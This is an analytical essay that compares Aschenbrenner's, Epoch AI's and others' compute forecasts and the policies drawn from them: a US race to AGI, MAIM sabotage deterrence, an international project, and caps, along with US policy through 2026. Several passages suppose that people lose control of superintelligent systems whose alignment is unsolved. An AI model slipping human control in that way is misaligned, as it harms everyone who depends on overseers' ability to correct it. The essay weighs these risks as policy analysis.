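# Opposite strategic prescriptions drawn from the same AI compute trend lines

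## The compute forecast that the four arguments share

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train an AI model. For the largest models it has grown several-fold a year for more than a decade, and many forecasters expect this growth to continue until about 2030, along with the gains in ability that have come with it. Writers on AI strategy start from that forecast and arrive at four policies that no government could carry out together. Some want the United States to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work of skilled people, including AI research. Others want states to deter one another's bids for dominance by threatening sabotage. A third group wants states to build frontier AI in a shared international project, and a fourth wants them to pause training runs or cap them by law. Since all four groups start from much the same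 forecast, their disagreement must have another source.

### The units of the forecast

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (Filan, 2024) describes as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train, a 2 followed by 25 zeros. Numbers this large are easier to handle in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a tenfold increase, and half an OOM is an increase of about 3.2x. Successive OOMs add, so half an OOM a year for four years comes to 2 OOMs, or 100x.

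The growth comes from better training methods as well as hardware. A method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the calculations has the same effect as a computer ten times larger. Forecasters therefore use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. A developer who uses 100 times more FLOP and methods that are 10 times more efficient raises effective compute 1,000-fold (2 + 1 = 3 OOMs).

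In the narrow sense, scaling laws describe how a language model's errors in predicting text shrink smoothly and predictably as developers increase compute and data. The forecasts also depend on the wider claim that useful skills improve along with the predictions. Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that they do in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay he published after leaving OpenAI. He cites OpenAI's results, in which performance on coding problems followed a consistent curve across six orders of magnitude of compute.

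The intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that might follow once AI systems can do AI research themselves. In Aschenbrenner's version, hundreds of millions of AGIs compress a decade of algorithmic progress into one year. His trend for algorithms is half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, so a decade's worth is about 5 OOMs. This part of his forecast departs from the trend, because he claims the line would bend sharply upward.

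### How Aschenbrenner reaches a factor of 100,000

Aschenbrenner took his starting figures from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the computing behind AI. Epoch AI estimated about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 (2020), and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Aschenbrenner counts about 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 1.5 to 2 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, for a total of 3.5 to 4, or 3,000x to 10,000x. He rounded the low end up a little, since the lowest GPT-4 estimate is 2,000x the GPT-2 figure. He adds 1 to 2 OOMs for better algorithms over the same years, which brings the total increase in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to 4.5 to 6 OOMs.

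He forecasts growth of 1 OOM a year, the sum of two rates. Frontier training compute has grown by about 0.5 OOM a year over the past decade and a half, and algorithmic efficiency has also improved by about 0.5 OOM a year. Researchers first measured the efficiency rate for image recognition between 2012 and 2021, and Epoch AI then found the same rate for language models, with wider error bars.

Four years at that pace give 4 OOMs, or 10,000x. Aschenbrenner's headline forecast is about 5 OOMs, or 100,000x, which is ten times what the rates alone give. He makes up the difference with ranges. By the end of 2027, he thinks 2 more OOMs of physical compute are very likely, on a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, and 3 OOMs are plausible, on a cluster costing $100 billion or more. For algorithms he gives 1 to 3 OOMs, with a best guess of 2. The combined range is 3 to 6 OOMs, and he settles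 on about 5. If algorithms contribute his best guess of 2, the total reaches 5 only with something close to the $100 billion cluster. His forecast also covers more than four years, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and 1 OOM a year from then to the end of 2027 gives 4.75 OOMs.

The missing OOM matters because he promises another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which was 4.5 to 6 OOMs. Five OOMs would fall within that range. Simple extrapolation gives 4, just below it, and his own low estimate is 3, far below it.

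His date for AGI also depends on a third ingredient, "unhobbling", which has no agreed unit. It means giving a model tools, time to reason step by step, and training that turns raw ability into useful work. His evidence is that METR, which tests AI models, saw success on its agent tasks rise from 5% with the bare GPT-4 model to nearly 40% with better training and tools around the same model. He treats these gains as roughly equal in size to the others but leaves them out of the OOM count. He does not mention the lack of a unit when he writes that AGI by 2027 requires only "believing in straight lines on a graph".

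### Epoch AI's projection to 2030

Two months after Aschenbrenner's essay, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at the institute examined whether training runs, then growing about 4x a year, could physically keep growing at that pace to 2030. In Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* they estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

- Electric power: 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP on one campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts, and 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ for a run spread over many sites.
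- Chip manufacturing: 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.
- Training data: 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.
- Latency, the unavoidable delay in passing results through a very large model: 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP.

Sevilla and colleagues concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, and that power would most likely be the first constraint to bind. Their power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts. A 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. But they expected chips to be 4 times more energy-efficient, a change of number format to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times longer, which together cut the power a run needs by a factor of 24. The 2030 run would therefore need about 200 times the power of the Llama run, or 6 gigawatts. They were estimating what developers could do, and mostly set aside whether developers would be willing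 to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

Going from GPT-4 in 2023 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 is a rise of 4 OOMs in seven years, which is 0.57 OOM or 3.7x a year. Counting from Llama 3.1 in 2024 gives 4.1x a year. Aschenbrenner's half an OOM a year is 3.2x. Over seven years, growth of 3.2x a year multiplies compute by about 3,000, and growth of 4x a year multiplies it by about 16,000.

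Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI both forecast a second jump the size of GPT-2 to GPT-4, but they measure it differently. Epoch AI's Sevilla and colleagues mean 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of physical compute by 2030, while Aschenbrenner means about 5 OOMs of effective compute by the end of 2027. His date is earlier because he also counts algorithmic progress. Their hardware forecasts hardly differ. Growth of 4x a year from GPT-4 gives roughly 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the end of 2027, and Aschenbrenner's 2 to 3 OOMs of physical compute give 2 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸.

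### Which document uses which figure

The Epoch AI projection entered the debate on international institutions within weeks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) models its proposals on the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and the NPT, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. It takes its figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP directly from Sevilla and colleagues. The best-known case for deterrence is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), by a safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. Its proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

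| Policy | Document | Trend figure | Origin of the figure | What the writer draws from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national race | Aschenbrenner | 0.5 OOM a year from compute and 0.5 from algorithms; about 5 OOMs of effective compute by the end of 2027 | Mostly Epoch AI | A US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, ahead of China |
| Deterrence | Hendrycks and colleagues | Compute has risen exponentially for decades; investment in AI training has doubled yearly | Historical data | States should threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance |
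| International project | Belfield | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁹ possible by 2030 | Epoch AI | A US-led project with allies, an inspection agency and a treaty on chips |
| Pause or cap | Belfield, on compute thresholds in regulation | 10²⁶ FLOP as the trigger for scrutiny, meant to rise over time | Regulation, including US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 | Reporting and tests above the line, perhaps later prior approval; a cap would turn the line into a ceiling |

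Aschenbrenner and Belfield use nearly the same figures for past training compute. They differ by a factor of two on GPT-2 (4 × 10²¹ against 2 × 10²¹ FLOP), which is trivial on this scale. Both rely on Epoch AI, so their agreement does not independently confirm the forecast.

Hendrycks and colleagues' figures are similar to these but not equivalent. Investment is measured in money, not FLOP, and its yearly doubling is slower than the 3.5x a year that Epoch AI now gives for the cost of training runs. Their introduction also describes only past growth, with no FLOP figure or date for its continuation. They use that growth as a reason to take superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) seriously, and their argument would not change if the rate were 3x or 6x.

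A cap would need regulatory thresholds, which depend on compute being a fair proxy for danger. The growth rate of compute determines how soon developers reach a threshold. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was 5 times the compute used to train GPT-4, so at growth of 4x or 5x a year, the largest runs would cross it in little more than a year.

Belfield writes that his scenarios would be much less motivating if scaling laws failed, or if algorithms or distributed training improved significantly. Better algorithms account for about half of Aschenbrenner's forecast and strengthen his call to race, but they would undermine Belfield's proposal because his institutions work by monitoring a few very large and expensive facilities.

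### The trend in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. That is 0.7 OOM a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and about 10,000x in total. The measured rate is somewhat above the one Sevilla and colleagues extended and well above Aschenbrenner's. It also roughly matches Epoch AI's figures for spending and hardware. Training costs rise 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar rises about 1.5x a year, which together imply compute growth of a little over 5x a year.

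Individual models have followed the trend less consistently. Starting from Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP), Aschenbrenner's rate implies about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, and a 4x annual rate implies about 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released that month, took about 5 × 10²⁶, so xAI was about where the 2024 projection would have put it. OpenAI was below the projection. Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, which is about a third of what Aschenbrenner's rate implies for that date.

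OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to advances in post-training, which refines a model after it has learned from a huge body of text in pre-training. Developers had been spending about 100 times more on pre-training than on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training far more productive, enough to cut pre-training about tenfold at equal performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI focused on post-training and kept the model small. If the older pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have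 the really big AI models gone?*.

GPT-5 was not an isolated case. Epoch AI noted that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than 3x its compute, whereas growth of half an OOM a year would have meant about 18x. The 5x trend describes the models that used the most compute, which were often not the best ones. Ability still kept rising. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Aschenbrenner can fairly cite this as an example of the unhobbling he predicted. It is a problem for anyone, including regulators, who infers a model's ability from its FLOP count alone.

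Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large share of the whole compute budget, after which further gains would again require larger runs. Outsiders have little way to check whether that happened. Epoch AI's summary page, which links to polling from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Grok 3, released in February 2025, had used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest known run had barely grown since then. Growth of 5x a year from Grok 3 would imply nearly 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. Either the largest runs stopped growing or their developers stopped revealing enough for anyone to estimate them. Missing information is at least part of the explanation, since Epoch AI's table of large models has no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Where Epoch AI infers compute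 from test scores, the average error is a factor of 2.2, or about half a year of growth.

Published compute figures for the closed models of 2026 are guesses. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5. If that is right, frontier training compute has grown by about 0.55 OOM a year since GPT-4, close to Aschenbrenner's rate and below Epoch AI's. The estimate is a forum author's inference and should carry little weight.

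Growth could also slow before 2030. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Run length has grown 1.4x a year, so if it stopped growing, a 5x annual trend would fall to about 3.6x. Leading developers have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* warns that growth in their compute will eventually be tied to total chip production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year. That is still 0.4 OOM a year, so these limits would delay the forecast levels of compute rather than rule them out. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, still finds scaling likely to continue through 2030.

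### From compute to AGI

The main objection to the forecast is that more compute will not lead to AGI by 2027. Kannegieter (2024) makes this objection in the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security*, though he accepts that scaling has produced impressive systems. He doubts that GPT-4 resembled a bright high-school student, since it failed at things any such student can do. He argues that language models match patterns rather than reason, that good training data may run out, and that nobody knows how to stop models from inventing facts. An AI system doing research would be useless if it even occasionally invented facts and then built on them.

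His evidence on reasoning is out of date because it predates the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024. He cited the Abstract Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles on which the best model scored 43% in July 2024 and people averaged 84%. Sevilla and colleagues had already estimated that there was enough data for training runs of at least 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, though in 2025 Epoch AI still listed a shortage of good data among the possible constraints.

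The worry about reliable work has held up better. In a November 2026 test included in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own staff. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that rank highest on its capability index. Aschenbrenner defined AGI as a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, and he forecast it by 2027. On that evidence, the compute trend has so far matched events better than the conclusion he drew from it, though his forecast has a year left to run.

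Kannegieter also makes a policy argument that holds even if he is wrong about the technology. A government that believes it has three years can justify nationalising laboratories or excluding foreign researchers, while one that believes it has thirteen has time for safety research and for building trust with rivals. Aschenbrenner's national project depends on the early date. Belfield has the opposite problem, because he expects his institutions to take years or decades to build and the compute projection he relies on ends in 2030.

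## The case for a US national project to reach AGI first

Aschenbrenner turns the compute forecast into a forecast about Washington. He expects the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, in a national security effort that he calls The Project, and he wants that effort to beat China. His argument has seven steps:

1. Effective compute keeps growing at about its past rate, so AGI arrives around 2027.
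2. AGI systems take over AI research and produce superintelligence soon afterwards.
3. The state that gets superintelligence first has a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all other states, nuclear powers included.
4. China can compete by building more than the US and stealing American algorithms.
5. If China won, its rulers could make their dictatorship permanent.
6. The US therefore needs a comfortable lead, which would also make the transition safer because the leader could afford to slow down.
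7. Private companies can neither protect such a lead nor be trusted with the result, so the government has to take over.

Only the date in step 1 comes straight from the trend line.

### From AGI to military dominance

The compute trend bears on the automation of research because developers can run copies of a finished model on the data centres that trained it, so bigger data centres mean more automated researchers. Those researchers might speed up progress by much less than their numbers suggest, since they would all need chips for their experiments, parts of the job might resist automation, and good ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner accepts that these objections have some force, but he would be surprised if 100,000 times more research labour failed to deliver a tenfold speed-up, which is enough to fit ten years of progress into one. He may be right, but this is a judgement about how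 research works, and FLOP counts can't confirm it.

He bases his claim of a decisive advantage on military history, mainly the 1991 Gulf War, and on what billions of automated scientists might invent, rather than on the trend.

### Whether China could compete, and whether it would try

Aschenbrenner argued that China could still compete to build AGI despite US export controls on advanced chips, which many people in 2024 thought had ruled it out. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as the Nvidia chips that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, by public estimates. He reckoned that Huawei's chips were only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money. By his figures, making the chip itself accounts for under 5% of the cost of an Nvidia processor, and processors account for 50% to 60% of the cost of a data centre. Tripling the manufacturing cost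 would then add at most about 6% to the cost of the data centre.

He thought electricity would matter more. The trillion-dollar cluster he expected around 2030 would draw 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of US electricity production. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the US has in total. The compute trend supports this part of his argument, because if the largest training runs keep growing, whoever can build power plants fastest has an edge. Epoch AI also expected power to be the first constraint on scaling.

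The American advantage lies in algorithms, which Aschenbrenner thought could be worth a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger within a few years. Since he expected effective compute to grow 10x a year, that would be a lead of one to two years, most of the lead he hoped for. He also thought Chinese spies could easily steal the algorithms, because security at the AI companies was poor and someone could explain the key ideas in an hour-long call. Worse, a spy could copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished system. With the weights of an automated AI researcher, China could start its own intelligence explosion, and it might finish first by taking fewer precautions.

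China could therefore compete, but Aschenbrenner's case also depends on it trying to, and he has no trend line showing that it will. He expects the leaps in AI capability that alarm Washington to alarm Beijing too, and he thinks the US should plan for an all-out Chinese effort. But in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that they saw no sign of a major Chinese investment in a Manhattan-type project for AGI. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and most of their influential advisers doubted that it was imminent.

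Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes much the same situation in 2026. The Chinese government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI and focuses on getting AI into ordinary industries. The five-year plan of March 2026 commits China only to exploring paths towards "general artificial intelligence". Beijing has also not moved to pool the country's computing power, which a state AGI programme would need. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, do want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American rivals.

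This weakens the case for racing now, because if China's effort depends partly on what the US does, an American race could provoke the Chinese effort that is supposed to justify it. It doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's prediction, since he expects China to mobilise only once the effects of AI become impossible to ignore.

### The fear of a permanent dictatorship

Past dictators needed soldiers and police who were willing to obey them, and none of their regimes lasted forever. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would remove that dependence. A ruler could program robot soldiers and police to obey him perfectly and use AI to watch every citizen for signs of dissent, so coups and uprisings would no longer threaten him. His regime could last indefinitely and impose its will on other countries.

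He writes that he wants a world where people can still experiment and correct their mistakes. His argument doesn't assume that Western values are the right ones, and he says he doesn't know what the right values are. He also admits that he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, so he relies on its record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong. This step of the argument rests on a political judgement about one government and a value judgement about how bad lasting tyranny would be, not on compute growth.

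The argument also applies to any ruler with an obedient robot army, including an American one. Aschenbrenner answers that US institutions have held up for more than two centuries, and he names generals' ability to refuse illegal orders as one safeguard. But by the same reasoning he applies to China, robots that always obey would remove that safeguard. He suggests that the Senate confirm The Project's senior officials, and he concedes that hardly anyone has worked out how its checks and balances would function. A reader could accept everything he says about Beijing and still not want any single government to hold this power.

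### What a lead would buy

The least obvious argument is that racing ahead would make the outcome safer. Aschenbrenner takes seriously the possibility that people lose control of superintelligent systems. Alignment, getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend, is unsolved for systems much smarter than their makers, and he thinks researchers may need to stop and check during the intelligence explosion.

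Suppose the US reaches AGI two years ahead of China, and its researchers can no longer tell whether their newest systems are trustworthy. They could stop for six months and still be eighteen months ahead, or they could move a large share of their computing power from making models more capable to alignment research. If their lead were only two months, a six-month stop would put them four months behind a rival they fear, so they would probably continue despite their doubts.

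This works only if the leader knows it is ahead and is willing to give up some of its lead for safety. Governments don't always know where they stand. Work on the Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb programme had failed, and during the Cold War American officials worried about a "missile gap" that didn't exist. There are also reasons to doubt that the US government would be willing to slow down. According to Lawfare, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered the integration of AI into a range of military systems and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Hegseth was writing about military AI in general, so this doesn't settle what he would do about a superintelligence, but an official with that view would have to change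 his mind before giving up any of the lead for safety.

Aschenbrenner also expects the US lead to make an agreement possible. He rejects an early treaty because he thinks cheating would be too easy. Instead, he would wait until it was clear that the US was going to win before offering China and other adversaries a deal. The US would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, stay out of their internal affairs and promise not to attack them with it. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules and limits on military uses. He bases this plan on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's offer to share civilian nuclear technology, and on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

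He also wants a tighter alliance, with Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries, to build AGI. His model is the Quebec Agreement, under which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their work on the atomic bomb.

He thinks adversaries would accept because they would know they had lost, and that the US should make the offer partly to head off a desperate attempt at sabotage. The promise not to interfere is the weak point, because if superintelligence could disable a nuclear arsenal, as he claims, nobody could hold the US to that promise afterwards. Chinese leaders would have to trust American intentions just when they could no longer resist the US, and they could see this coming years in advance.

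### Why the government would have to run it

Aschenbrenner describes himself as a believer in the private sector who came to favor a national project after working at an AI company. His main reason is security. He doubts that any private company could keep out Chinese intelligence agencies if they made stealing model weights their top priority, and he thinks stopping them would take vetting and physical protection that only a state can provide. He also objects to a chief executive commanding something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and he expects regulation to be too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week.

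Aschenbrenner imagines the Project as something like the relationship between the Pentagon and Boeing, perhaps a joint venture of cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government. It wouldn't have to be a nationalised laboratory. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

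The case for a national project rests mostly on judgements about institutions. The compute trend supports it through cost, since spending on that scale looks like a job for the state. So far, though, companies have paid for the growth themselves. The historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, an Arabic edition of one of his columns, points out that they first used their own large cash reserves and increasingly turn to Wall Street. The argument for a government takeover therefore has to depend mostly on security and command.

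### Forecasting a race and causing one

Aschenbrenner writes that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He thinks the US government won't let a startup develop superintelligence, and he bases this on how governments have acted once a threat became visible. In early 2020 few Americans took Covid seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The government moved more slowly on the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter of 1939 it formed a committee that gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

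He recommends a government project as well as predicting one. He writes that the United States must win, that The Project is the only sane option, and that an early start would be better than a late one. The prediction makes the recommendation look stronger than it is, because if a government project is coming anyway, the only thing left to discuss is how to run it well. That may be why he dismisses the idea of a pause only in passing.

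Critics drawing on securitisation theory, a school of international relations, reply that a forecast like this helps to bring about what it describes. In this theory, an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority declares it a threat to survival and the audience accepts extraordinary measures in response. For example, a missile that kills five people across a border counts as an attack, while pollution from a power plant that kills ten usually doesn't. If that is right, Aschenbrenner is helping to make AGI a national security issue as well as observing that it is becoming one.

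The critics also argue from history. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied ten attempts to treat something as a danger to all humanity, from nuclear weapons to the ozone hole. He found that the great powers failed to deal with the danger when each thought mainly about its own survival. The comparison is imperfect because rivalry may have been strongest where the technology had the most military value, and the ozone hole had none.

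The prophecy can fulfil itself only if it changes what governments do. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in a 2025 paper, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that the US–China race began as a fiction and largely remains one. He argued that the real race is between American companies, some of which use the threat of China to win lighter regulation and other favours. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a race is under way.

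The story is older than Aschenbrenner's essay. A Transformer article based on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote traces it to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to the New Yorker, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. Aschenbrenner went on to found a hedge fund, now worth more than $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Those investments are a reason to check his claims carefully, but they don't show that the claims are false.

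There is much less evidence of an effect on China. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the opening line of the US government's AI Action Plan, which declares a race for global dominance, made life harder for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that China will feel compelled to race if that narrative takes hold. Neither source shows that Chinese policy has changed. Much of the published case also goes back to Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it has fewer independent sources than it appears to.

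### US policy up to December 2026

Something like The Project gained official support in November 2024, five months after the essay, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), published two months later, found that the idea hadn't yet had much influence on military or industrial policy. Most American politicians had the more modest aim of a general technological lead over China.

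The Biden administration introduced export controls in October 2022 partly because it feared that China would reach AGI first. That was close to Aschenbrenner's reasoning, but the administration left AGI development to companies instead of starting the national project he favored.

The Trump administration also describes AI as a race, but it defines winning differently. Its 2025 AI Action Plan calls it "imperative" that the US and its allies win, and proposes fewer regulations, faster construction and more AI in government, especially the military. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Selling chips abroad is a success under that definition, but under Aschenbrenner's, selling them to China gives away part of the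 lead. The administration has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Officials compare the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, to the Manhattan Project. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy chose the mission's first 278 projects in July 2026 from more than 5,000 applications, with over $5 billion of federal money committed. Universities lead 168 and companies lead 19. The projects apply AI to fields such as nuclear energy and new materials, and nobody in the programme is trying to build AGI.

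In autumn 2026 the government began to use Aschenbrenner's vocabulary. On 29 September the president signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). A new government website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says that America is in a race for super intelligence and intends to win it. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. But The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office's programmes continue unchanged, and that under Marine Corps guidance "super intelligence" covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI.

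The measures leave the companies in charge. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Under the accord, which Trump called morally binding, six companies promised to monitor their own models and hire outside auditors.

A few days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Vance and the treasury secretary among its members. Its job is to coordinate federal agencies and their dealings with the companies, though InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ ανακοίνωσε ομάδα για την AI μετά τη συμφωνία αυτορρύθμισης* (2026) noted that its oversight powers were unclear. The Justice Department followed in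 November with its own task force. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate prosecutions and protect American AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals. This relates to Aschenbrenner's worry about theft, but prosecution mostly happens after secrets have been stolen.

The companies met the Force in December. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

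| Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027 or 2028 | US policy in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The government directs AGI development | A federal task force coordinates agencies and talks to companies |
| The leading laboratories merge | Six separate companies sign a voluntary accord |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | Over $5 billion for AI in science, and faster permits for data centres |
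| Researchers work under state security at a secret site | Companies guard their own models, and the Justice Department prosecutes misuse |
| The US restricts rivals' access and keeps its lead | The US exports its technology widely and allows some advanced chips into China |

il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica* compares Trump's decision to put superintelligence under his intelligence chief with Roosevelt's decision to hand the bomb to the military in 1942. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* argues the opposite, because the government started and ran the whole bomb project and has done neither with AI. Mint describes 2026 better, but Aschenbrenner's deadline runs to the end of 2028, and he expected a slow, clumsy beginning like the uranium committee's. The Super Intelligence Force could turn out to be such a beginning. His prediction will have failed if, at the end of 2028, the laboratories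 are still separate companies that decide for themselves what to train.

The administration has so far taken only the goal of winning the race from Aschenbrenner's argument. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that both known and unknown risks grow when the US isn't leading, which is close to Aschenbrenner's view. But Aschenbrenner wanted the lead partly so that the US could slow down when it had to, and Trump says that nobody should slow AI development.

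## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China's leaders accepting a deal when they see that they are losing, which he expects them to do. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang say they think a losing state would try to wreck the winner's project first, and they propose to build stability on that threat. If the United States and China can each cripple the other's project, neither has much reason to start a sprint to superintelligence. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers hold back because neither would survive the other's retaliation.

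### Why a state would attack a rival's AI project

A rival's superintelligence endangers other states in two ways. If the rival keeps control of it, its AI scientists could invent weapons faster than anyone else could copy them, perhaps including some that defeat nuclear deterrence. If the rival loses control, the system threatens everyone. Beijing or Moscow would therefore have reason to stop an American project whether they expected it to succeed or to go wrong. Promises wouldn't help much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an American assurance of peaceful use would not reassure Russia.

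States also have the means to sabotage rival AI projects. Frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. The compute trend supports this argument, since the training run Epoch AI projects for 2030 would draw about 6 gigawatts, and a project of that size is hard to hide or defend.

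Supporters of MAIM and of an American race both start from the long exponential growth of computing, and both expect automated research to fit about ten years of progress into one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which would match the working time of a million researchers. Like Aschenbrenner, they assume only a tenfold speed-up from this. At that speed, a six-month head start is worth about five years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner concludes that the US has to reach that point first, while Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that no other great power could safely let it do so.

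In a footnote on first-strike incentives, Aschenbrenner concedes a premise of MAIM, that a state about to be overpowered has reason to attack while it still can. He nonetheless wants the US to race and to leave the deal until late, and that timing is the weak point of his plan. If MAIM is right about how states behave, China would act before the American lead became clear, because afterwards it would be too late.

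### The escalation ladder and the rest of the strategy

The threatened attacks would escalate from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks, and then possibly to physical attacks on data centres. In the worst case, the attacker would widen the conflict to targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder measures gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether those measures are enough.

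Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect deterrence to stay stable by itself. They want governments to make the escalation ladder public, so that neither side mistakes a small attack for the start of a war, and to say which projects they would attack and which they would tolerate. They also call for inspections and for building data centres far from cities, and they advise against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could take for preparation to break out.

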